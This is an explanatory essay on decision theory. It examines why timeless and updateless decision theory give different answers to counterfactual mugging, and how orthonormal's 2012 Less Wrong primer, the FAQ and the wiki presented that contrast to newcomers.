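# TDT and UDT on counterfactual mugging, and orthonormal's Less Wrong primer

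## What the primer says about TDT and UDT

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it knows and what it wants. Vladimir Nesov posed it on 19 March 2009 on Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. Writers differ on which side of the coin is the bad one, so it is clearer to speak of the paying branch, where Omega asks for money, and the reward branch, where it may give you some.

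Nesov sets up the problem to rule out the easy reasons to pay. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract binding yourself to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so paying does nothing for your reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, for readers who believe that every quantum possibility happens in some parallel world. The coin then lands the same way in nearly all those worlds, so almost no copy of you collects the $10,000. A plan to pay was worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but following it afterward looks like throwing away $100.

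On the usual account, two theories developed on Less Wrong give opposite answers to counterfactual mugging. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision computation wherever that computation occurs, given what it has observed. This agent refuses to pay. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent pays. It picks a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, and chooses the one that does best by its prior, the probabilities it held before the observation in question. Under most theories, an agent first updates its probabilities on what it sees, so any possibility the observation excludes drops to zero, but a UDT agent picks its policy without this step.

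In 2012 the Less Wrong user orthonormal introduced TDT and UDT to beginners in *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer*. Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem does not appear in the primer or in the long comment thread below it. The primer summarizes each theory in one sentence, and a reader who already knows the problem can infer from these summaries, with a little help, that the theories disagree on it.

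### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Orthonormal treats a decision theory as an algorithm that takes in knowledge and goals and returns an action or a plan. One commenter objected that most decision theories aren't algorithms because nobody could run them. The one for chess, for example, would need to search the whole game tree. *Decision Theory FAQ* describes the usual formal model, which has acts, states of the world and outcomes. You choose an act without knowing the state, and the act and state together determine the outcome. For example, someone deciding whether to buy fire insurance doesn't know whether the house will burn.

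A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent acts that way. An even chance of 0 or 10 is worth as much as a certain 5. The theories at issue agree on all of this but, as another commenter pointed out, they disagree about what "if the agent acts that way" means.

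Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard view, tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The primer approaches it through games in which an agent X and other agents all move privately and at the same time. X assumes that its choice is independent of theirs, so the others would do the same thing whatever X chose. In the first version of the post, orthonormal derived this independence from the fact that causes come before effects. The commenter timtyler replied that it doesn't follow, because identical twins' shared genes make their decisions correlated without anything travelling backwards in time. Orthonormal agreed and rewrote the passage to make independence an assumption.

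In Newcomb's problem, the assumption costs X money. Omega shows X a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. X may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega has already predicted X's choice, and put the million in only if it predicted that X would one-box. As a CDT agent, X reasons that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. X therefore two-boxes and gets only $1,000, because Omega predicted this and left the opaque box empty. X's cousin Z, who doesn't follow CDT, one-boxes and gets the million.

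Orthonormal argues that this is a fair test, not a trick that rewards irrational people, because Omega's payment depends only on which action it predicts, not on the reasoning behind the action. CDT fails in the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which involves no alien. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 70 and the other player gets 10. A CDT agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, though it could prove that both will make the same move, so it gets 30 instead of 50.

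### Five requirements that both theories meet

Orthonormal then lists five things to ask of a better theory. They are good at catching CDT. None of them separates TDT from UDT.

Some of the listed criteria concern the theory's form. It should be at least as formalizable as CDT and reasonably simple, without special rules for awkward cases. These criteria are irrelevant to whether to pay Omega.

The theory should also give answers at least as good as CDT's. It should get every one-player game right, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it should do no worse than a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), provided the other player can do the same. Orthonormal thinks this excludes evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. An evidential agent one-boxes, but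 it seems to go wrong on the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. The agent gives up smoking to avoid the bad news, though quitting does nothing about the lesion. TDT and UDT agents don't make that mistake. They also agree with each other in ordinary one-player games, where the payoff after one observation doesn't depend on what you would have done after a different one. The best overall policy in these games consists of the best act for each observation, so updating on the observation before choosing makes no difference.

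The remaining two requirements are about prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent should reach mutual cooperation with at least some partners with whom a CDT agent ends up in mutual defection. It should never cooperate with a partner who defects, and should arguably defect against one who would cooperate regardless. In Newcomb's problem, it should one-box. TDT and UDT agents can both do all of this because they choose before learning anything about what the other side has done, including what is in the opaque box. They have no observation to update on, so the disagreement between the two theories about updating doesn't affect their choices here.

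A much later post, *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5*, classifies decision theories along several axes. One axis is how a choice made before receiving information should relate to choices made afterwards. TDT and UDT split over counterfactual mugging along that axis, and the primer's list has no test for it.

Orthonormal names three candidates, TDT, UDT and ambient decision theory (ADT), and says that all three "seem to meet these criteria". Orthonormal also treats them as a single group in the comments. When Nesov complained that the subject was "way too infantile" for the label "advanced decision theory", orthonormal replied that the theories that pass all five conditions needed some name, and started a separate thread to find one.

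### What a reader can infer from one sentence each

The summaries come with a warning that they "massively oversimplify".

In the primer's version, a TDT agent treats its decision as the cause of both its own action and other agents' valid predictions of that action. It then picks the decision that works best on that model. An exchange in the comments shows why the word "valid" matters. A reader imagined an AI that ran CDT a year ago and has since turned itself into a TDT agent, while Omega fills the opaque box according to the old program. The reader asked whether the new agent would one-box and find nothing. Orthonormal answered that it would take both boxes if it knew that Omega had simulated its CDT ancestor. The present decision doesn't affect that prediction, which tracks a different computation.

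The sentence on ADT is vaguer. It mentions "a kind of diagonalization", a self-referential technique from logic, which lets an agent predict the effects of each option without its own eventual choice upsetting the prediction. A commenter gave a more usable account, which Wei Dai defended in the replies. It says that all three kinds of agent decide a logical fact, which is what their own program outputs, and that the consequences of the decision are whatever follows logically from that fact. An ADT agent counts only the consequences it can prove. A UDT agent assigns them probabilities, using a "math intuition module" that nobody had specified. TDT also draws on Judea Pearl's formal theory of causality, which the commenter admitted to not understanding. This account distinguishes the theories by their use of logic and causation and doesn't discuss updating.

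Orthonormal writes that a UDT agent looks for "the best policy for all possible versions of you to employ, on average". In Nesov's problem, the possible versions of you include one whom Omega asks for $100 and one who gets $10,000 if the other would pay. Paying beats refusing by a wide margin when averaged over the two. The word "possible" matters because it keeps the second version in the average even after you have seen the coin land against you. So it follows almost directly from the primer's wording that UDT pays.

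The TDT half is harder to derive. Orthonormal writes that the decision should be the one that "works best", but doesn't specify over which possibilities. If the agent has updated on the coin, only the paying branch is left, and the best decision there is to keep the $100. If it hasn't, its decision also determines what Omega predicts on the reward branch, and a reader could take the same sentence as advice to pay. To reach the usual verdict, a reader has to add that a TDT agent chooses given what it has observed, which orthonormal's summary leaves out. Orthonormal implies the contrast only by mentioning possible versions of you in the sentence about UDT and not in the one about TDT.

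### The transparent boxes

One reader asked whether anyone knew on which problems UDT, TDT and ADT give different answers, rather than how their underlying concepts differ. The summaries don't include this information, and no one replied.

Elsewhere in the thread, though, orthonormal gave part of an answer in passing. The commenter ksvanhorn had argued that Newcomb's problem doesn't require a new theory, since CDT handles it once you draw an arrow in the causal diagram from your decision to Omega's prediction. Orthonormal replied that the trick is having a general theory that draws the right links in problems too complicated for common sense, and gave the example of a variant in which the big box is transparent too. In that variant, orthonormal said, a CDT agent will always find the big box empty and take both boxes, while a UDT or ADT agent will always find it full and take only that box.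 Orthonormal added in brackets, "TDT might two-box in that case, actually."

Suppose Omega fills the big box only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that updates on seeing the million would give probability zero to the box being empty. It would take both because leaving the $1,000 could no longer affect whether the million is there. But Omega predicts this and leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees the million. A UDT agent uses its prior to compare whole policies. It finds that "take one box on seeing it full" leads to a full box, and it follows that policy even after seeing the money.

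*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a later theory from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes that sticking to it is rational in the same case. The critique argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly all the people who irrationally take one go home with a million and most of those who rationally take both go home with $1,000.

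This is the closest the primer or its comments come to counterfactual mugging. In both problems, the agent observes something that makes a previously attractive policy look like a pure loss. But the one-boxer who gives up $1,000 gets a million dollars, while the person who pays Omega never gets anything in return. Someone could therefore accept one-boxing with transparent boxes and still refuse to pay the $100. Orthonormal also hedges the remark with "might" and gives no argument for it.

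### The sequel that stopped short

The primer ends by pointing to a more technical sequence. In its opening post, *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (24 March 2012), orthonormal promised "almost-explicit versions" of causal, timeless, ambient and updateless decision theory, set in a tournament between computer programs. Comparing the timeless and updateless versions there would have been the natural way to show where the two theories disagree.

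Part III, from 14 April 2012, reached TDT. Two programs play a game, and each can read the other's source code and the code of the game. The TDT program considers a set of conditional deals of the form "if I deduce that you are doing this, I'll do that". It finds the one that gives the best result against its opponent, checks that the opponent would respond the same way to the TDT program itself, and if so carries out its side. Two such programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic that here lets each program's proof that the other will cooperate support the other's proof. Orthonormal later found a flaw in the main result, wrote a post in August 2012 giving up on the algorithm, and then repaired the proof in a follow-up.

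A program in the tournament reads code and outputs a move. It never sees a coin land or looks into a box before choosing, so the tournament doesn't involve updating and can't include the kind of case on which TDT and UDT differ.

At the end of Part III, orthonormal admits that TDT remains under-defined for bargaining and that it "falls short of common sense" on one notable problem. Part IV was meant to take this up, but it seems never to have appeared. The later posts that link back to the primer include Parts I, II and III but no Part IV, and after repairing the proof, orthonormal planned to extend the algorithm to other games. Orthonormal also does not seem to have named the problem anywhere in the sequence.

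The wording fits counterfactual mugging rather badly, although that problem is the tempting guess. Nesov himself presented paying as the answer that seems absurd once the coin has landed, so if anything, common sense favors keeping the $100. The transparent boxes are at least as good a candidate. Orthonormal had already suspected that TDT goes wrong there, and it is much easier to accuse an agent of lacking common sense when it ends up with $1,000 while others collect a million.

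## Why TDT refuses and UDT pays

The primer's sentence on TDT leaves out the premise that the agent takes the coin flip it has just seen as given. With that premise, two short calculations are enough to distinguish the theories. It is less clear that TDT as Yudkowsky described it includes the premise, and people on Less Wrong were still arguing about this in 2012.

### TDT's calculation

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) uses two calculators to explain why TDT treats a decision as the output of a computation. One is on Mars and the other is on Venus, and both are about to multiply 123 by 456. You have inspected both and know their exact physical state, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you then learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows. In a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, a correlation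 like this needs a common source. The factory that made them can't be the source, because you already know their exact state when they left it. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

A TDT agent puts its own decision into the graph in the same way. One node stands for what its decision computation returns. An arrow runs from there to the agent's act, and another to Omega's prediction, since Omega predicts by working out what that same computation returns. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the node to that option, traces what follows along the arrows, and averages the utilities. In symbols, it picks the action A with the highest total, over all outcomes O, of

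U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the box-arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". The coin enters through the last three words. The agent has seen it land, so the paying branch has probability 1 and the reward branch 0:

- Pay: 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100
- Refuse: 1 × $0 + 0 × $0 = $0

Setting the node to "pay" still changes what Omega predicts, as in Newcomb's problem. But on the paying branch Omega asks for the $100 whatever it has predicted, so no money depends on the prediction, even if Omega is infallible.

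A TDT agent does not always hold fixed what it has observed. Yudkowsky (2009) discusses Parfit's Hitchhiker in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. You are dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver who can predict you well will take you to the city only if you are going to pay $100 on arrival. Once in the city, a CDT agent sees no reason to pay. A TDT agent pays because its rescue depends on its decision, and it recomputes everything that depends on that decision, including facts it already knows. It concludes that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert.

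The coin flip in counterfactual mugging doesn't depend on anything you decide, so TDT treats its result as fixed. But the contents of a transparent box do depend on your decision, because Omega filled the box based on its prediction. By Yudkowsky's rule, a TDT agent should therefore reason as it does in the city in Parfit's hitchhiker, and take one box. This goes against orthonormal's suspicion that it might take two, and makes counterfactual mugging the cleaner test of the difference between TDT and UDT.

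*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a theory that does hold every observation fixed, "updateful FDT" (FDT is functional decision theory, the later theory from Yudkowsky and Soares). It combines TDT's idea of logical causes with ordinary updating, and it takes both transparent boxes. So it isn't quite the theory Yudkowsky described in 2009, but both give the sum above for Omega's coin.

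### UDT's calculation

A UDT agent leaves the two branches at the odds they had before the toss:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

The agent knows how the coin landed. It uses that observation to recognize that it is choosing how to respond to being asked for $100, but not to change the weights it gives heads and tails.

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the Less Wrong user AlephNeil explains this by drawing the game as a tree. You choose at a point on the paying branch, and Omega acts on its prediction of you at a point on the reward branch. AlephNeil then replaces Omega's point with a second point at which you choose, and supposes that you can't tell the two points apart. You have to do the same thing at both, so you are choosing once for both branches. Paying costs $100 on one branch and brings in $10,000 on the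 other, which is an ordinary and very good bet.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a policy instead of an act makes no difference if you still condition on what you have observed. If you compare the policies "pay when asked" and "refuse when asked" but hold the coin at the side you saw, you get −$100 and $0 again, because neither policy's sum includes the reward branch.

Logical causation isn't essential either. The same paper describes an updateless version of CDT, which asks what would happen, by ordinary physical causation, if the agent had a different decision rule. It defects against an identical twin, because you need logical causation to see that your choice settles the twin's. But it takes one box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because Omega's prediction depends on the agent's decision rule. By the same reasoning, it should pay in counterfactual mugging,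 though the paper doesn't discuss that problem.

### Dai's program

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. The algorithm receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The world is a program that calls S. To choose well, S must find the output that makes the world program run as S prefers.

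Dai's model of counterfactual mugging is a program of a few lines that takes the result of the coin. It makes heads the paying branch, whereas Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) makes it tails. The AI starts with a balance of $100. On heads, the program runs S with the input "heads", and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it never asks S for a decision. It runs a function called Omega_Predict, which works out what S would have returned on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". If Omega is always right, the final balances are:

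| What S returns on "heads" | Paying branch | Reward branch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The averages are $100 higher than before because of the starting balance, and the gap between them is still $4,950.

S never sets the probability of tails to zero. Dai does allow a shortcut that often has the same effect, in which S ignores any world program that never calls it with the input it has received and doesn't depend logically on its output. The tails run meets the first condition, since nobody asks S for money there, but fails the second, because the result of Omega_Predict depends on what S returns on "heads". The tails run therefore stays in the sum, whereas ordinary updating would have removed it.

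In ordinary one-player games, S still gives the same answers as an agent that updates. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each ball comes out, the AI states the probability that it will be red, aiming for the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. If the first ball is red, the best forecast for the next is 4/9, which is what updating would give.

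Dai also assumes that utility equals the balance in dollars. This matters because the AI in the program hands over everything it owns. If its utility were the logarithm of its balance, a common way to model risk aversion, a balance of zero would be infinitely bad and the same UDT agent would refuse, though it would pay if it started with $1,000.

### How accurate Omega must be

On accuracy, Dai says only that choosing to pay must make Omega more likely to predict payment "by a sufficiently large margin". The margin is easy to work out from the program. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S would pay, and q the probability that it predicts payment if S would refuse. The average balances are then:

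- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000p) = $50 + $5,000p
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000q) = $100 + $5,000q

Paying wins if $5,000 × (p − q) is more than $50, or p − q > 0.01. Being a payer therefore has to raise your chance of a favorable prediction by more than one percentage point. If Omega is equally good at spotting payers and refusers, and is right with probability a, then p is a and q is 1 − a. The condition becomes 2a − 1 > 0.01, so Omega needs to be right more than 50.5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. The threshold is this low because the $5,000 prize is a hundred times the $50 payment.

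Whether a UDT agent should pay depends on how much Omega's prediction varies with what the agent would do, not just on how often Omega is right. Suppose 99 people in 100 would pay, and Omega predicts payment for everyone. Omega is right 99% of the time, but p and q are both 1, so paying gains nothing and a UDT agent keeps its $100. For a TDT agent that has seen the coin, the values of p and q make no difference, because both multiply a prize that the agent has already ruled out.

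### Why one output is enough

An agent following the theory in Dai's 2009 post looks for the best output for the input it has received, which isn't quite choosing a policy. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister compares this version, UDT1, with Dai's revision, UDT1.1. For an input X, a UDT1 agent scores each output Y by averaging utility over the ways the world programs might run if it returned Y on X. A UDT1.1 agent scores whole mappings from inputs to outputs. It finds the best mapping before looking at its input, then returns the output that mapping gives for that input.

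The two versions can give different results when you have to coordinate with yourself. For example, one copy of you is told "1" and another is told "2", and they win a prize only if they name different letters. The best answer to "1" depends on the answer to "2", so copies who each look for the best answer to their own number might both say A. Someone choosing the whole mapping from numbers to letters can pick A for "1" and B for "2".

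In counterfactual mugging, the agent makes a decision on only one input, because Omega asks it for nothing on the reward branch. It therefore has no decisions to coordinate across inputs, and the only policies worth comparing are its two possible outputs, pay and refuse. As a result, UDT1 gives the same answer as UDT1.1.

### Whether TDT really refuses

The calculation for TDT at the start of this section is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky's first statement on the problem was more tentative. In July 2009, before publishing any account of TDT, he listed counterfactual mugging, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, among the problems the theory couldn't solve. He thought the right answer was obviously to pay. An agent that expected to meet many such problems would rewrite itself into one that pays, so only paying is reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent wouldn't want to change how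 it decides. But he had no "general theory which replies 'Yes'". The difficulty was that by the time Omega asks, you already know you won't get the million.

This means that Yudkowsky had no way to derive paying from TDT as it stood, and it attributes the problem to what the agent has learned. That is slightly weaker than saying that TDT refuses. A month later, after Dai's post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* still listed open problems in TDT and acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with UDT. Dai credited Nesov with solving counterfactual mugging by not updating.

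A reply in one Less Wrong thread was blunter. A commenter had proposed handling such cases by having agents care about parallel versions of themselves who had received slightly different information. The reply objected that this wouldn't help, because an agent that has updated gives the other branch negligible probability, so the branch barely counts however much the agent cares about it. According to the reply, TDT still uses the updated probabilities "and therefore fails on Counterfactual Mugging", while UDT throws the probability distribution out. That last claim is exaggerated, since a UDT agent needs its prior to calculate the $4,950 expected value of paying. Yudkowsky is more accurate in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, where he says that UDT, in TDT's terms, has a "never-updated weighting on all possible universes".

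That gloss also shows how little separates the two theories here, since TDT's formula yields $4,950 for paying if you use the weights from before the toss. One commenter argued along these lines that updating isn't part of TDT, which tells you what to do given your beliefs and isn't at fault if those beliefs are wrong. That's a fair point about the bare formula, but it doesn't fit well with how Yudkowsky presented the theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives "to update probabilities appropriately" as the principle behind the choice of theory. The passage is about imperfect simulations and logically impossible worlds, so it is only indirect evidence about a coin. The paper also puts off the formal statement of the algorithm, so there is no official procedure to run on Nesov's problem.

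Nesov raised a different doubt while discussing another game. Omega tosses a coin and has you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the version of you that would have seen the other side. Omega knows what that version would have chosen. One participant first said that a TDT agent would defect, for the same reason it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, but then took this back. The opponent isn't real, but your real payoff depends on Omega's prediction of the opponent, who decides as you do. With the primer's payoffs, you get 50 if you cooperate and 30 if you defect. So a TDT agent can take account of people who don't exist, as long as its actual payoff depends on them.

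Nesov claimed that a suitable causal graph can make a TDT agent agree with any UDT decision, including the decision to pay Omega. In counterfactual mugging, the graph would have to explicitly contain the reward branch as something the agent cares about even though it never happened. The agent would only have to care a little, since at these stakes paying is better whenever a dollar on the unreal branch is worth more than a hundredth of a real one. Nesov granted that TDT doesn't arrive at this "naturally" and that someone has to add the extra dependence by hand.

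The reply was that this changes the agent's utility function, and that it isn't interesting to make one decision theory imitate another by giving the agent new goals. Nesov answered that if the translation between the theories were natural enough, it would reveal something about what each can express. Asked for an example that gets TDT to pay, Nesov said the disagreement had been with the argument, not the conclusion. The objection to changing the utility function seems right. Nesov's problem is hard because you want money you can really have, and someone who also values money on a branch that didn't occur faces an easier problem.

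In October 2012, Stuart Armstrong worked through the graphs to find out exactly why what Armstrong called "naive TDT" seems to fail. The stakes were again $1,000 and $1,000,000. Before the agent knows the result of the toss, the coin and the agent's decision both affect how much money it ends up with, and committing to pay has an expected value of $499,500. Armstrong then added the information that the coin had landed on the paying side. In the new graph, paying only loses $1,000. Naive TDT therefore recommends committing to pay before the toss and refusing to pay after it, a reversal Armstrong blamed on updating on the result.

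A commenter objected that Armstrong had described TDT as cutting the decision node off from its history, when it should condition on the starting state of the agent's program. Armstrong corrected the post, but the verdict stayed the same. Another commenter saw no inconsistency in TDT's answers. If Omega explains the deal and learns the agent's answer before revealing the coin, a TDT agent agrees to pay. If Omega reveals the coin first, the agent refuses. These situations have different graphs, so the theory may reasonably give different advice. This defends TDT's consistency, but the agent still refuses in Nesov's problem, where Omega reveals the coin first.

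Armstrong also found a version in which a TDT agent would pay. Suppose Omega predicts you by running a simulation so detailed that you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation. Hearing that the coin landed against you then no longer proves that it did. If Omega runs the simulation only on the reward branch, and you think you are equally likely to be either, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 in the original stakes. This is the same value again, but now for an agent that has updated on everything it knows. The agent has to care about the real person's money even if it is the simulation. The simulated Omega also has to tell it something false about the coin, which fits poorly with the premise that Omega never lies. Nesov's post requires only that Omega can compute what you would do, so an agent with good reason to think it isn't a simulation would still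 expect to lose $100 by paying.

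## How newcomers met the contrast

A beginner on Less Wrong was unlikely to start with Dai's program or Armstrong's graphs, because the site had easier introductions, including orthonormal's primer, a long FAQ and a wiki. None of the three gives both TDT's and UDT's answers to counterfactual mugging.

### Who used the primer

Orthonormal posted *Decision Theories* on 13 March 2012, and it has since received 111 points and 174 comments. That day, the organizer of a Los Angeles meetup linked to it as an introduction to the topic in *West LA Meetup*, the announcement for the following evening's meeting. The meeting was also open to people who had never read Less Wrong.

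The Seattle group met on 1 April. Its organizer recommended the primer as "good background material" and planned to go through it, along with some puzzles that the standard theories handle badly. Someone called Guy had offered to bring more puzzles. The group may have discussed counterfactual mugging that afternoon, but the primer would not have introduced them to it.

Other links to the primer appear in two "Stupid Questions" threads from 2012, an open thread from March 2013 and a July 2014 comment in the site's sixth welcome thread. Beginners ask questions in threads like these, so people were probably still sharing the primer with them two years after it came out.

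The post that announced "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" in June 2013 also links to the primer. In the paper, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) build programs that read each other's source code and use provability logic to decide whether to cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate without being identical, and neither cooperates with an opponent that defects. This is close to the primer's standard for a better theory in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Patrick LaVictoire, who is orthonormal, co-wrote the paper, so the link is poor evidence that the primer influenced anyone else.

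LaVictoire also prompted the most recent use, in April 2025, when a reading group at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, invited people new to Less Wrong's core essays to hear him speak on "Decision Theory in Hindsight". He had worked on the subject in the 2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organization. According to the announcement, he considered the 2012 post "still a not-half-bad preparation". These links show that people used the primer for 13 years, but not how much it shaped anyone's views on TDT or UDT.

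### What its readers asked for

One commenter on orthonormal's primer wrote that it had finally made clear how anyone could justify two-boxing. Another, Curiouskid, wanted it placed among the site's core essays, where new members would find it, and wedrifid thought it should at least become the basis of a wiki page.

The highest-scoring comment came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked for an equally clear explanation of the more advanced theories. Orthonormal agreed that those theories needed a non-technical introduction and that no existing post seemed to provide one. Another reader, scmbradley, who had defended two-boxing, asked in what sense an earlier prediction could depend on a later choice. The exchange ended with scmbradley writing, "I guess I need 'Other Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer'."

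Sniffnoy complained that the primer introduces CDT's weakness through games with other agents, even though the theories can differ when no other agents are involved. Orthonormal replied that they couldn't think of a one-player game in which CDT and TDT disagree.

Nearly all of this concerns the contrast between CDT and its rivals, which is how the primer divides the subject. It groups TDT and UDT together as theories that pass the same tests, so a newcomer who read no further would have had little reason to suspect that the two conflict.

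### The FAQ leaves out UDT

*Decision Theory FAQ*, last updated in March 2013, includes counterfactual mugging in a series of problems that cause trouble for one theory or another, after Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Agents that follow CDT or EDT (evidential decision theory) refuse to pay Omega. The FAQ grants that refusing seems intuitively right, but suggests that a rational agent arguably shouldn't be the type of agent that loses, even if it can lose a particular bet. Agents that refuse Omega do worse on average than agents that pay.

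The section on TDT comes later, and gives the usual verdict that a TDT agent keeps its $100. The FAQ concedes that this may be surprising after TDT's success in Newcomb's problem, and puts the refusal down to the agent's knowing how the coin landed. (At this point the coin has landed heads, although the FAQ's own statement of the problem has Omega ask for money on tails. A careful beginner could lose some time over that.)

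The FAQ concludes that, for anyone who thinks a theory should make its followers "win", TDT is a step in the right direction but needs more work. It covers CDT, EDT, TDT, and a recent academic proposal called benchmark theory, but has no section on UDT, which already recommended paying Omega. So its readers learned that TDT recommends refusing to pay and that this might be a defect, but not that Dai had proposed a theory without it. Some of them may have been aspiring researchers, since MIRI's research guide of November 2014 linked to the FAQ.

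One reader objected that Newcomb's problem and its variants didn't belong there because they are underspecified. The reader argued that if Omega can read and run your code in advance, you are choosing which code to submit, and you should submit code that one-boxes. If a bug instead makes Omega's prediction independent of your choice, you should take both boxes. The reader thought that any sensible theory gets both cases right, and that one-boxers and two-boxers simply have different cases in mind.

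This objection doesn't remove the dispute over the coin, whatever its merits for Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent can accept that Omega has read its code correctly and still refuse to pay, and Nesov makes clear that you choose after the toss.

### The wiki calls TDT's answer undefined

According to the old Less Wrong wiki's entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, UDT pays because your decision can influence both branches, while CDT and EDT refuse. The entry describes TDT's answer only as "seems undefined".

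The entry adds that Yudkowsky favored paying if Omega makes such offers repeatedly, because paying improves the chance of getting the $10,000 next time. Paying makes sense in a repeated game, and the entry notes that CDT seems to recommend it there too, but Nesov's game happens only once.

"Undefined" describes Yudkowsky's tentative first remarks on the problem better than the causal graphs, which definitely imply that TDT refuses to pay once the result of the coin flip is known. A beginner who read both the FAQ and the wiki would have found two different answers for TDT and no explanation of the difference.

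LessWrong's current entry on the problem still gives the "undefined" verdict. It says people generally agree that you should commit to paying if you get the chance beforehand, and disagree only about what to do if you didn't. It also credits Nesov with pointing out that the slogan "rationalists should win" could count against paying, since you already know that the rewarding outcome didn't happen.

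Most of the new material consists of variants. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which Chris Leong and cousin_it proposed independently, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Another variant replaces the coin with a digit of pi that you don't know.

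Scott Garrabrant's variant is a card game without Omega. You draw a high or a low card and may show it. Your opponent, who can predict your strategy but can't see your face, then states the probability that your card is high, and you lose the square of that number in dollars. If your card is low, showing it reduces your loss to zero. But if you always show low cards, a hidden card must be high, and you lose a dollar. If the two cards are equally likely, showing low cards loses 50 cents a game on average, while never showing any card loses 25. Garrabrant prefers this game because counterfactual mugging feels like a trick, whereas here you create the situation yourself by withholding information.

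The entry ends with a distinction that would have helped the primer's readers. In some problems, such as Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, being updateless gives you a better result in the situation you are actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to another possible version of you. A newcomer who has only seen TDT and UDT succeed on the first kind of problem cannot tell that they give different answers on the second.

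LessWrong's separate entry on UDT uses the coin differently, to illustrate dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent would commit in advance to one choice but makes another when the time comes. For example, someone might set an early alarm and then keep hitting snooze. CDT and EDT are both inconsistent in this way about Omega's offer, but they change their answers at different times. A CDT agent agrees to pay only if you ask before Omega has made the copy it uses for its prediction. An EDT agent agrees until it learns how the coin landed, which is also when a TDT agent changes its answer.

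The entry doesn't make that last comparison. It describes TDT and UDT as having very similar motivations, and explains that Dai developed UDT partly because Yudkowsky was slow to publish TDT. The main difference it names is that TDT is closer to CDT in how it works out the consequences of a decision, while UDT is closer to EDT. So the entry uses counterfactual mugging to contrast UDT with CDT and EDT, and treats TDT as similar to UDT, much as the primer does.

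### Charity behind a veil of ignorance

Other newcomers learned about counterfactual mugging without learning about TDT or UDT. In November 2018 a programmer read about it on Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and wrote a short post titled *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”*. The programmer had no patience for the "self-proclaimed 'rationalist' silliness" in the rest of Alexander's article, but liked the thought experiment.

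In Alexander's version, God asks for $5 and would have given a reliable payer $1,000,000. Alexander expects most people to refuse, but thinks you would probably want to program an AI to pay. The same argument implies that you should become someone who pays. If choosing is a bit like deciding what kind of person you are, perhaps you should hand over the $5 even now. This is close to UDT's reasoning about policies, though Alexander doesn't name UDT in the passage.

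Alexander then turns to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before the decision, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if made rich, provided the other would do the same. Should the rich person give now? Alexander admits that he skips some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict the rich one's behavior, or made the resolution before knowing the result.

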